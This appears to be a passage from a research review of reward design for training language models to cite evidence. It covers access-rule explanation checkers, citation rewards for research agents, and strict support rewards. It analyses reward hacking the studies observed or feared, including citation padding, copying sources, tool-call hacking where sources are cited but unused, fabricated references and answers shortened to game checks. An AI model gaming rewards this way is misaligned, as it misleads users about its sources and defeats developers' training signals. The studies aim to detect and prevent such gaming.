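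The third used Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, as a judge and ended at 0.865. Haiku only identified which facts an explanation cited, and the program still determined whether those facts mattered. The result is therefore little evidence about judges that have to assess support themselves, since a judge's strength may matter much more in that task.

### Auditing a checker before training

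Arunkumar and colleagues argue that developers can predict these outcomes by auditing the checker before training. For each of 60 requests, their program generates six kinds of test explanation: a faithful one, one with half the needed facts, one that cites everything, one with no reasons, one with the wrong decision, and one with only irrelevant facts. It then scores each explanation with both the checker and the exact reward.

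Selection error is the probability that the checker misranks two explanations whose exact rewards differ. A tie in the checker's scores counts as half an error, so a checker that gave every explanation the same score would have a selection error of 0.5. The signed gap is the checker's average score minus the average exact reward. A checker is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

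| Checker | Selection error | Signed gap | Outcome | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | control | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | padding | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | padding | 0.692 |
| Decision word only | 0.453 | +0.163 | saturation | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | dilution | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | dilution | 0.678, 0.648 |
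| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | dilution | 0.641 |
| Related facts merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | no harm | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | no harm | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | no harm | 0.865 |

These values come from an audit on the kinds of rules used in training. A first audit, on one fixed set of rules, gave similar figures for most checkers, including 0.504 for the decision word and 0.208 for sufficiency, but a lower figure, 0.132, for recall alone.

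Neither number is enough by itself. The checker that merged related facts was slightly optimistic and did little harm, because it rarely got the order wrong. The one with 30% noise got the order wrong more often than the sufficiency checker did, yet cost about the same. Saturation requires a third measurement, the share of training steps in which the scores within a group differ, which a short pilot run can provide. With $s$ for selection error and $u$ for that share, Arunkumar and colleagues fit

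$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where damage is the shortfall in true reward compared with the exact-reward runs. The constant $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic checker does about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. Their explanation is that an optimistic checker pays for some bad behavior that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds credit for good behavior.

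For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204. For the decision-word run, it gives 0.071, less than half the actual 0.158. The close fit elsewhere deserves some caution because the researchers ran this audit after the 13 runs it describes. The table's labels also don't always match the size of the loss. The second run with merged facts, labeled harmless, lost 0.065, while the run with 5% noise, labeled diluted, lost 0.051. The two control runs differ by 0.067.

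The study presents selection error as an answer to a finding by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, they found that a checker's overall error rate doesn't predict the result of training. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. Rejecting some right answers mostly slowed learning, while accepting some wrong ones could halt it early or destroy it. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting them on only one side produced worse models than accepting them on both, even though the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start.

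Selection error wouldn't have predicted the one-sided checker's worse outcome. When answers are either right or wrong and the checker accepts every right one, each wrongly accepted answer ties with the right one, so selection error is exactly half the rate of wrong acceptances. By that measure, the one-sided checker would have done better in an audit. Selection error adds information when rewards are graded, as they are for cited reasons, but it doesn't solve the problem in general.

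An audit also depends on its test cases. The sufficiency checker's flaw showed up because the researchers had thought to include an explanation that cites everything, but a grid of invented examples would miss a trigger that nobody had suspected. In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it and kept doing the arithmetic, so its accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse. When the word was "python", the model wrote code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers could partly explain such differences by sampling answers from the untrained model and measuring how often a phrase appeared and whether answers containing it tended to be right.

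Others have also looked for checker errors before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) stress-tests the software that assigns rewards. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited coding tasks by sampling 16 programs per task from an untrained model to find tasks whose tests accepted faulty code. The correlation between a task's audit score and the amount of wrongly rewarded code during training was 0.80.

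The weak tests did little damage, however. Zhang trained matching models on the original tests and on a much larger set of extra tests, and after 400 steps the models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new tasks. Most of the faulty programs were mistakes that the model already made, and it didn't make them more often as training went on. Padding may be more harmful because it is a single habit that raises the reward on almost every question, whereas a weak test accepts only particular wrong programs for a particular task. Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might exploit more weaknesses in the tests.

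### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote their training program in a different software framework and repeated the sufficiency experiment with Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. They varied the initial supervised training, the numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters. In all 10 runs, damage was positive and the policy cited more facts than its exact-reward counterpart. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven runs. When they continued one of the weaker Phi runs to 300 steps, the number of cited facts kept growing, but the damage was −0.011, indistinguishable from zero.

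The recall-only checker did even more damage than the sufficiency checker under the same conditions, 0.122 compared with 0.083. The checkers with outdated rules and merged facts again did almost none. The decision-word checker did 0.019 damage in one run and 0.094 in another, so a policy can drift even when its reward no longer provides a learning signal.

The size of the damage did not replicate. The original sufficiency runs lost an average of 0.218 against the exact-reward runs, while the new ones lost between 0.017 and 0.096. With the constants from the original experiment, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the first replication run, nearly four times the measured loss of 0.084. Refitting the formula to the new runs gave fitted values of 0.565 for optimistic checkers and 0.175 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic checkers were still worse by a factor of 3.2, but the 95% interval for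 that factor runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

The researchers wrote down their predictions, then tested several explanations for the smaller losses. Changing the number of trainable parameters made no difference. Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits, as in the original runs, gave a loss of 0.034, and storing the trainable part at higher precision gave 0.076. The cause of the gap is still unknown.

A model may need to reach a certain level of competence before it pads harmfully. Phi lost 0.017 after short initial training and 0.087 after longer training. But the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the idea is plausible but weakly supported.

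### Real access rules

The rule sets in these experiments were synthetic, but Arunkumar and colleagues also converted 14 public access policies into the same form and tested the trained models on 80 requests under five of them. The model trained on sufficiency still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965. Its precision was 0.702, about the same as before reinforcement learning.

By the paper's own definition of true reward, padding did no damage on real rules, although the paper describes it as damage that carried over to them while the aggregate score hid it. The padding model scored 0.779, the highest of the six models tested, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two trained on the exact reward, although all the confidence intervals overlap. Some of the real policies involve only a few facts, so padding lowers the score only slightly. If there are three facts and two of them matter,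 citing all three still earns 0.80. The true reward is computed exactly, but its balance between precision and recall is a choice, and someone who reads explanations to find out which facts mattered might want precision to count for more.

The researchers learned little about damage from training on the real policies. The model already did well on them, more than half of the exact-reward steps produced no update, and no checker's damage was distinguishable from zero.

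Arunkumar and colleagues trained models with at most about 4 billion parameters and used one basic method for all the reinforcement learning. The task is also much narrower than open conversation. The prompt contains the rules and the decision, so there is no uncertainty that would call for hedging. The results therefore bear only on the support half of a certainty-versus-evidence score.

In open conversation, or when a model cites web pages, no program can list every minimal reason, so a precision term would need an approximation. A developer could remove one citation at a time and check whether the others still support the claim. That would catch plain padding. But if two sources each support the claim on their own, the test would mark both as unnecessary, whereas the exact reward counts both as relevant. Scoring each source separately would avoid this, but it would reject sources that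 support a claim only in combination.

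## Research assistants rewarded for citing sources

A research assistant searches the web or a library of papers, then writes an answer that cites what it found. Access rules have an exact checker, but these answers don't, so developers reward something easier to measure, such as whether a source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, or whether the sources lead to a correct answer.

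### A citation reward inside a larger reward

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with about 8 billion parameters to write long answers with citations. Some of their training questions came from Search Arena, whose users tended to vote for answers with more citations, but the reward did not use those votes. For each question, a language model searched the web and wrote a rubric, or list of criteria. A judge then scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the weighted result was the main reward. During training, the rubric writer compared the policy's latest answers and added criteria that credited strengths the rubric had missed or penalized bad habits. Three auxiliary rewards covered format, searching and citations.

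A citation reward of this kind can work in four steps. A program extracts the claims from an answer. For each claim, a judge decides whether the cited passages together support it (recall) and what share of those passages are relevant (precision). The program combines the two into their harmonic mean, called F1, and averages it over the claims. Finally, it adds some credit for the share of citations that resolve, meaning that they point to a source the model actually retrieved. With weights chosen for illustration,

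$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,V$$

where $\overline{F_1}$ is the average F1 and $V$ is the share of citations that resolve. Suppose an answer makes four claims, every citation in it is real, and an uncited claim or an answer without citations scores zero on the relevant term.

| Citations in the answer | Average F1 | Share resolving | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
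| One irrelevant source | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| One supporting source | 0.25 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Supporting sources for three claims | 0.75 | 1 | 0.85 |
| The same, plus an irrelevant source on the fourth claim | 0.75 | 1 | 0.85 |
| The same three, plus an irrelevant source beside one of them | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |

With these numbers, most of the reward for a first citation does not depend on relevance. An irrelevant source earns 0.40, and a supporting one earns only 0.15 more. Adding an irrelevant source after that earns nothing, and it lowers the reward by 0.05 if the answer already cites a supporting one. The incentive to cite anything also weakens during training. Once every answer in a GRPO group cites only real sources, the resolving term is the same for all of them and drops out of the advantages.

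A policy can also earn a perfect F1 by copying a sentence from a source and citing it. Shao and colleagues give this as an example of reward hacking that a negative criterion can catch. But they discard new criteria on which all the answers in a group get the same score, so a criterion against copying works only while some answers are copied and others aren't. If all of them are copied, the criterion is discarded, though it would not have affected the advantages anyway.

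Shao and colleagues used the citation reward for only the first 650 steps of a much longer run. They also split one run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without, and the two performed comparably. They conclude that the rubrics drove the improvement from reinforcement learning. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 after supervised training to 65.6 after reinforcement learning, and the score on a benchmark of scientific questions that also grades citations rose from 72.3 to 88.3.

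These results show that a model can learn to write well-cited answers under a mixed reward. They provide little evidence about whether the citation reward would resist gaming if it were a large part of the total, since training puts little pressure on the policy to game a reward that barely affects the result.

### Rewarding only the existence of a source

A student project made existence almost the whole reward. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a report for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer medical questions with references. The model had no search tool, so it had to recall the references from memory. A program looked up each one in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two scholarly indexes. If an answer had $N$ references, of which the program found $N_v$ and failed to find $N_f$, its reward was

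$$R = \frac{N_v - 2N_f}{N} - 0.1\,u$$

where $u$ is the share of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references scored −1.

On 40 test questions, with four answers to each, the program failed to find 85.5% of the untrained model's references. After 750 training steps this failure rate was 76.7%, and the number of verified references had risen from 168 to 287. By step 1,479 the failure rate had risen again to 79.7%, though the fall in reward over the same period was small enough to be noise. A 3-billion-parameter model also peaked at step 750. An untrained 70-billion-parameter model did better than either, with a failure rate of 68.5%.

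Goyal ran six checks for gaming on the step-750 model. The first four covered references recycled across questions, duplicate references within an answer, markers in the text that didn't match the reference list, and sentences with four or more citations. None of these had become more common. The fifth covered answers with a positive reward. Before training, these averaged 2.5 references, compared with 7.2 for all answers, so they scored well by citing little. After training, they averaged 7.5, compared with 7.7 for all answers. The sixth showed that the improvement came mainly from the worst answers, as the share of answers with only fabricated references fell from 39% to 28%.

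The report concludes that the gain is genuine. The fifth check is weak evidence for that, because only three of the 160 answers (1.9%) had a positive reward before training and four (2.5%) afterwards. None of the six checks tests whether a reference is relevant. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained one cited better-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. Some of those are probably good citations, but a famous paper is also the safest choice when any real paper earns the same reward.

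Part of the gain may also come from the model leaving out details that the program could check. The share of references with a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, fell from 54% to 14%. The program failed a reference if its DOI led to a different paper, but searched by title and author if there was no DOI. A real paper with a wrong DOI could therefore pass once the model dropped the DOI. This removes an error, but doesn't mean the model recalled more real papers. Rescoring the untrained model's references without their DOIs would show how much of the 8.8-point gain this explains.

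The model also failed to find two strategies that would have scored higher. One was to cite nothing, which scores −1. The other was to attach a single famous paper to every answer, which would have scored at least 0.9. Ignoring the small penalty for uncited sentences, an answer with references scores $3v - 2$, where $v$ is the share of them that are real, so citing references scores higher than citing none only if more than a third are real. After training, fewer than a quarter were, and the average reward was −1.31. The model probably missed both strategies because it rarely wrote answers with so few references and so had little chance to learn from them. Longer training or more varied sampling might have uncovered either one.

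Training hardly changed how much the model hedged. It used 4.18 hedges per 1,000 characters at the start, 4.05 at step 750 and 4.23 at the end. The reward gave no credit for marking references as doubtful, even though most of them were doubtful.

### Did rewards teach released models to invent citations?

If ordinary training often rewards models for looking well sourced, models that have been through it should invent more citations than models that haven't. Naboulsi (2026) tested this in a self-funded preprint, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before giving any model a question.

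The main analysis used 12 openly available models from three families, two based on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2. Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and a model from each of three later stages: supervised training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and the final release. All 12 answered 900 questions, divided equally among law, medicine and other academic research. A third of the questions concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. The models had no search tool.

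Each question came with four prompts. One added nothing, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. That produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated, so an answer with no citations counted as not fabricated.

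Asking for citations had the largest effect. The table gives the estimated percentage of answers with a fabricated citation. The last two rows add three more models, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B.

| Models | Plain question | Asked for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original 12 | 9.0 | 0.8 | −8.3 |
| Later stages, original 12 | 34.2 | 73.7 | +39.5 |
| Base, all 15 | 11.9 | 10.1 | −1.8 |
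| Later stages, all 15 | 35.2 | 74.9 | +39.8 |

The base models' low fabrication rates don't show that they were more careful. The OLMo base model cited a source in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release, so it had few opportunities to fabricate one. Qwen's base model did cite, and its observed fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much as it did for the later-stage models.

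The number of citations explains a good deal of the effect. When Naboulsi held that number constant across all 15 models, the odds ratio for the difference between base and later-stage models fell from 6.75 to 2.28. Longer answers don't explain the effect. Among the later-stage models in the original 12, asking for citations produced 28.4 points more fabrication than asking for a long answer.

Fabrication rose steeply with training stage. On questions about obscure sources, where a real source exists but the model probably can't recall it, fabrication went from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. But the rise was no steeper on those questions than on others, so Naboulsi's main prediction about training failed. The odds ratio for the extra rise was 1.09 with 12 models and 0.93 with 15, and both confidence intervals include 1. The analysis had a 73% chance of detecting an effect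 of the expected size at the usual significance level with 12 models, and an 83% chance with 15.

The timing of the rise also counts against a simple explanation based on rewards. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised training and 17 times as high after preference training, with no further increase in the final release. Most of the rise therefore came during supervised training, which teaches models to copy example answers and has no reward to hack. The example answers may have come from models trained on preferences, but that would be a less direct effect of rewards.

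To see whether a carelessly designed reward would favor the later models, Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It preferred the final OLMo model's answer to the base model's 85.8% of the time. When the two answers had the same number of citations, the rate fell to 51.6% and nearly all the comparisons were ties, so the classifier was rewarding quantity. It also seems to have learned by distinguishing trained models' answers from base models' answers, so its preference may show little more than that trained models cite more.

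In a separate experiment, a linear classifier trained on the internal activations of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model separated real from fabricated citations with an AUROC of 0.886 on new questions. Naboulsi warns that this doesn't show the model knows which citations are fake. It does suggest that the activations contain some of the information needed to place hedges well, but a reward for the number of citations would not encourage the model to use it.

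The study's correction shows that a database lookup used as a reward could reward fabricated citations. At first, a program checked the citations against scholarly and legal databases, and a model judge with web search reviewed only those the program hadn't confirmed. This had worked on an earlier set of answers, where the judge disagreed with 4.3% of the program's confirmations. In the new answers, a blind check by hand found that 8 of 20 confirmed citations were fabricated. The judge then reviewed the 6,852 confirmed citations that could change an answer's classification and labeled 1,836 of them fabricated. Naboulsi reports every main result with and without this correction, and the conclusions are the same. The correction widens the gap between later-stage and base models in their response to the request for citations from 33.5 to 47.8 points, and the gap between asking for citations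 and asking for length from 12.6 to 28.4.

Goyal measured a false-positive rate of zero for the lookup program in the student project, but only on a fixed set of 47 references. A lookup that works on one set can fail on another, and training keeps changing the references a model produces.

Naboulsi's corrected figures are also uncertain. In a sample labeled by hand by only one person, about a fifth of the citations that the judge had marked as fabricated were real. The judge also became more likely to mark citations as fabricated partway through the work, though there was no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. The differences between groups are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

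The study concludes that the reward possibly leads models to invent sources, but that this is not proven. Models from later training stages follow instructions better, so they may instead invent sources because someone asked for sources and they had none. The study didn't train matched models with different rewards, which would be needed to settle the question.

### Citing sources without using them

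A search tool makes it easier to cite real sources, but an assistant can retrieve a document, cite it and write what it would have written without it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. The assistant earns its reward by calling tools in the right format and answering correctly, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools returned.

Their evidence comes from DeepResearcher, an existing training method that rewards only format and correct answers. They retrained it with a larger set of tools, and the resulting agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. It also did worse than the original on several sets of questions, despite having more sources. These results show that the agent chose its tools badly, but not that it ignored the search results, since search snippets alone may answer many of these questions.

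In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher carried on as though it had found the information it needed, while their own agent responded that it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool. Ma and colleagues say the contrast was consistent across questions, but they show one example and give no rate.

Their remedy builds a similar test into training. After each search, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite their identifiers. It earns +1 for a step if the format is valid, the identifiers exist and the citations fit the verdict, and −1 otherwise. An agent could easily game this reward alone by calling every result helpful and citing any of them.

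The second reward reduces the incentive to do this. If the agent called the results helpful, a program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic and measures the probability of a "yes" again. The reward is the drop in that probability, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, and no change gives zero. If the agent said the results were unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage written by a language model, and the reward is the rise in the probability of a "yes". In the main experiment, the program did this for at most one step per attempt.

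For the third reward, a judge scores how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. As the agent gets more answers right, the weight shifts from this score to correctness, which weakens the incentive to support the final answer with evidence.

The trained agent, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave better answers than DeepResearcher with the same tools. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions that require several facts, a model judge accepted 67.2% and 78.0% of the new agent's answers, compared with 61.7% and 67.4% of DeepResearcher's. On five sets that the new agent hadn't trained on, it led by 4.2 to 8.5 points, even though DeepResearcher's training had covered the kinds of questions in two of them. Adding a useless tool lowered the new agent's score on biomedical questions from BioASQ by 1.7 points, while the original DeepResearcher's score fell by 7.1.

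The rewards may not explain all of this lead, because the new agent first learned from examples written by GPT-5 and DeepResearcher apparently didn't. But the examples weren't enough by themselves, since an agent trained only on them scored 45.5% and 41.9% on the two main sets. In other tests, changing two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result, and removing the reward for supported answers often made training collapse.

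None of these figures directly measures how often an agent cites something it didn't use. The replacement test in the reward also covers only the verdict on helpfulness, so an agent could learn to recognize off-topic text and still ignore on-topic text when writing its answer. The inserted passages have to look relevant but don't have to be true, so the agent is rewarded for becoming more receptive to plausible text that may be false. A better evaluation would change a key fact in the cited source and count how often the final answer changes with it.

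### Citations that form a chain to the answer

Another remedy is to require the cited facts to lead to the answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) do this in *Chaining the Evidence* with citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR). The method uses artificial questions that require several linked facts and have a known short answer. In an invented example, a question asks for the birthplace of the architect of a museum in a town founded by a certain explorer. A language model breaks the question into four statements: the explorer founded the town, the museum is in the town, the architect designed the museum, and the architect was born in the place given as the answer.

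A judge first checks whether the final response names the town, the museum, the architect and the birthplace. It then checks whether the cited pages support each statement with those names filled in. Finally, a program starts from the answer and follows the supported statements that share a name. If the pages support everything except the link between architect and museum, the program can reach only the statement about the architect's birthplace. The score is 1 out of 4, even though the pages support three statements. This prevents an agent from earning reward for well-sourced facts unconnected to its answer.

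The total reward for an attempt is

$$R = 0.7\,A + 0.3\,A\,\frac{C}{C_{\max}}$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $C$ is the chain score, and $C_{\max}$ is the best chain score among the attempts at the same question. A wrong answer earns nothing however good its citations are. A correct answer earns 0.7 without any supporting citations and up to 1 with them.

Citations can matter more than the 0.3 weight suggests. If all the attempts at a question are correct, the chain scores alone determine the advantages, and the 0.3 weight doesn't shrink them. Questions that the agent already answers reliably therefore train it in how to cite.

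Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters and tested them on four benchmarks of difficult searches. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models could work with up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model and training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
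| 4B, correctness only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 4B, correctness and chain | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 30B, correctness only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30B, correctness and chain | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Rewarding correctness alone did little at this length and sometimes lowered scores, while adding the chain reward raised them on every benchmark. For the larger model, the chain reward's lead over correctness alone was 5.2 to 7.2 points at this length, but only 1.9 to 4.0 at 64,000 tokens, the limit used in training. A likely reason for the chain reward's advantage is that agents trained only on correctness learn to stop once they have a plausible answer, while the chain reward encourages them to check the remaining facts. Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduced shortcuts and made checking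 more thorough. The benchmark scores measure only answers, so they don't show whether readers could rely on the citations.

An assistant can still pad its citations because the judge considers all the cited evidence together, as the sufficiency checker for access rules does. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages, which rules out the most extreme padding, but a question with four linked facts needs far fewer.

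The method also depends on knowing the right answer in advance, which is impossible for many questions people ask a research assistant. Every wrong answer earns zero, so an agent that reports what it found and admits that it couldn't identify the architect earns the same as one that invents a birthplace. Because a guess has some chance of being right, this reward encourages the agent to guess when it can't find enough evidence.

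## Models rewarded for making no unsupported claims

A developer can also use a support detector only to penalize unsupported claims, giving full marks when it finds none. This discourages guessing. The model can earn full marks by learning which of its claims are sound, but it can also earn them without learning this, by saying less, copying its source or hedging.

### Saying less

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Half of the 4,000 training prompts came with a document. A judge labeled each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradicted or needing no evidence. The strictest reward was 1 if the answer had no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise.

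Under this reward, an extra claim can only lower an answer's chance of passing. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with 16 claims passes 19% of the time, and an answer with four claims passes 66% of the time.

In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, though Wang and colleagues give no figures. They responded by adding a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, so their main results probably understate how much the strict reward alone would shorten answers.

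They also tried rewarding completeness. For each question, two language models listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists into a rubric of at most 25 points, some required and some optional. The coverage score $C$ is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer. Once an answer has all of them, optional points can add up to 0.2. The reward that worked best overall in the study was

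$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,P$$

where $G$ is the strict support reward and $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. Another reward replaced coverage with a small bonus for the number of supported sentences.

The table shows results on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark where answers must come from a supplied document. The figures are averages over two judges.

| Reward | Qwen: fully supported | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims | DeepSeek: fully supported | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims |
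|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 44% | 0.60 | 9.5 | 37% | 0.62 | 18.4 |
| Support only | 81% | 0.43 | 4.6 | 76% | 0.42 | 7.4 |
| Support, detail and preference | 71% | 0.55 | 8.9 | 65% | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| Support and coverage | 61% | 0.72 | 13.8 | 78% | 0.73 | 16.5 |
| Support, coverage and preference | 58% | 0.75 | 15.4 | 77% | 0.70 | 13.7 |
| Coverage only | 25% | 0.85 | 28.4 | 29% | 0.86 | 32.2 |

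The strict reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers from Qwen and more than doubled it for DeepSeek, but both models made less than half as many claims and covered less of what the question needed. Adding coverage to the reward reversed the loss of coverage without reducing support for DeepSeek, but support fell by about 20 points for Qwen. The paper's summary table swaps the DeepSeek results for "support only" and "support, detail and preference", so it isn't certain which row belongs to which reward, but coverage fell sharply in both.

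Much of the apparent gain in support comes from shorter answers. Before training, Qwen made 9.5 claims per answer, and 44% of its answers were fully supported. If claims fail independently, this means about 92% of claims were supported. At that rate, cutting the answer to 4.6 claims would raise the share of fully supported answers to 67%. Brevity could therefore explain about three-fifths of the rise from 44% to 81%.

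The rest of the rise suggests that the remaining claims were somewhat more likely to be supported, at about 96% each. But the same rough calculation also gives about 96% for the model trained on support, coverage and preference, which made more than three times as many claims, and 95% for the model trained on coverage alone. The coverage-only model has a low share of fully supported answers mostly because it made 28 claims. Wang and colleagues likewise report that support per claim changed much less during training than their other measures. An all-or-nothing score therefore exaggerates both the benefit of the strict reward and the harm of the coverage reward.

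The study's headline figure also overstates the coverage lost to the strict reward. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen's coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334 under that reward. About 70% of the fall comes from one benchmark, which asks for biographies from memory. Coverage on that benchmark dropped from 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward, including coverage alone, so the strict reward can't be the cause. The loss on FACTS Grounding is better evidence, because the rewards that included coverage raised coverage on that benchmark.

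The combined reward works by encouraging the model to include some points that may be unsupported. Suppose a question has ten required points and the answer so far has a 60% chance of being fully supported. Covering one more point adds 0.032 to the reward. If that point has probability $q$ of being supported, including it also lowers the expected reward by $0.5 \times 0.6 \times (1-q)$. Including the point therefore raises the expected reward overall when $q$ is above about 89%. Under the strict reward alone, including it never raises the expected reward.

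The combined reward is still flawed because a single unsupported sentence reduces $G$ to zero, so any further ones carry no penalty. Rewarding the share of supported sentences would penalize each unsupported one.

The strict reward also made Qwen's creative writing worse. On creative-writing prompts, a judge preferred Qwen's text to that of a fixed comparison model 20.8% of the time before training and 10.8% afterwards. After training with the combined reward, it was 29.2%.

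### Bonuses for detail

The reward with a bonus for supported sentences adapts one that Xilun Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. Their version uses VeriScore, a program that extracts the claims from an answer, searches the web for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. If an answer makes $N$ claims and $S$ of them are supported, the reward is

$$r = \frac{S}{N} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu P$$

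where $P$ is again a judge's view of the answer's relevance or quality, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are small weights.

The logarithm discourages very short answers, but it still leaves an incentive to cut claims. With $\lambda = 0.1$, as Wang and colleagues used, and leaving out $P$, an answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 1.13. Cutting it to one supported claim lowers the score to 1.07, but cutting it to three supported claims raises the score slightly, to 1.14. A trivial fact also adds as much to the bonus as an essential one. In the table above, the bonus kept Qwen's answers close to their original length, but their coverage still fell a little.

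Another reward from 2025, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, has no bonus for detail. A program retrieves documents related to the answer, and a verifier checks whether they contradict it. The reward is 1 if they don't and 0 if they do. A model can therefore get a 1 by saying nothing or by inventing a claim about a subject that the documents don't mention.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both rewards on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Despite the loopholes, neither reward made the models fall silent. The test also uses VeriScore. Precision is the share of claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the typical number for that kind of question, capped at 1. The final score is the F1 of the two.

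Neither reward improved precision much. Averaged over five sets of questions, precision fell by as much as 2.0 points or rose by as much as 2.4, depending on the model and reward. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward, but its precision stayed near 63%. The improvement must have come from recall, so the model was making more supported claims without becoming more selective. Qwen3-4B's recall and F1 both fell slightly.

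These were baseline runs in a paper that proposes a competing method, and Luo and colleagues may not have tuned them as carefully as their own method. Both rewards also came with a KL penalty, which discourages a sudden collapse in length. The results therefore don't contradict the early fall in length that Wang and colleagues saw under their strict reward.

Models trained to refuse when they were likely to be wrong did far worse on this test. Qwen3-4B's F1 fell from 60.6 to 37.9, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 55.8 to 7.9. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since an answer with no supported claims gets zero even when the model had good reason to refuse. But when a model knows some of the answer, refusing also withholds that part.

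### Cutting the right claims

Luo and colleagues' own method tries to remove only the doubtful parts of an answer. It starts from a simple decision rule. If a correct claim brings a benefit $u_1$ and a wrong one does harm $u_2$, the model should include a claim when its probability of being right is at least

$$\tau = \frac{u_2}{u_1 + u_2}$$

If a wrong claim does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 80%. The strict support reward is the extreme case in which $u_1$ is zero and no uncertain claim is worth making.

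To build training examples, they had a model reason about a question and answer it. VeriScore then checked each step of the reasoning, and a program labeled the step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 rewrote the answer so that its facts came only from reliable steps, with instructions to soften or omit the rest. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 found nothing new in 96% of the rewritten answers. The model was trained to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answers. Because this training was supervised, there was no reward to exploit. Smaller models also received further training from a larger teacher.

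Qwen3-4B's precision rose from 55.1% to 64.1% after the supervised training, while its recall fell from 75.0% to 68.7%. Training with the teacher brought recall back up to 73.1% without lowering precision. Across three Qwen models, final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, but the reasoning before them shrank by only 3% to 13%.

Answers lost more than half their length with little loss of recall. Some of the lost text was probably filler. The cap on recall may explain the rest, because an answer that already has the typical number of supported claims can drop any extra ones without lowering its recall. The recall figure therefore doesn't measure how much correct information readers lost.

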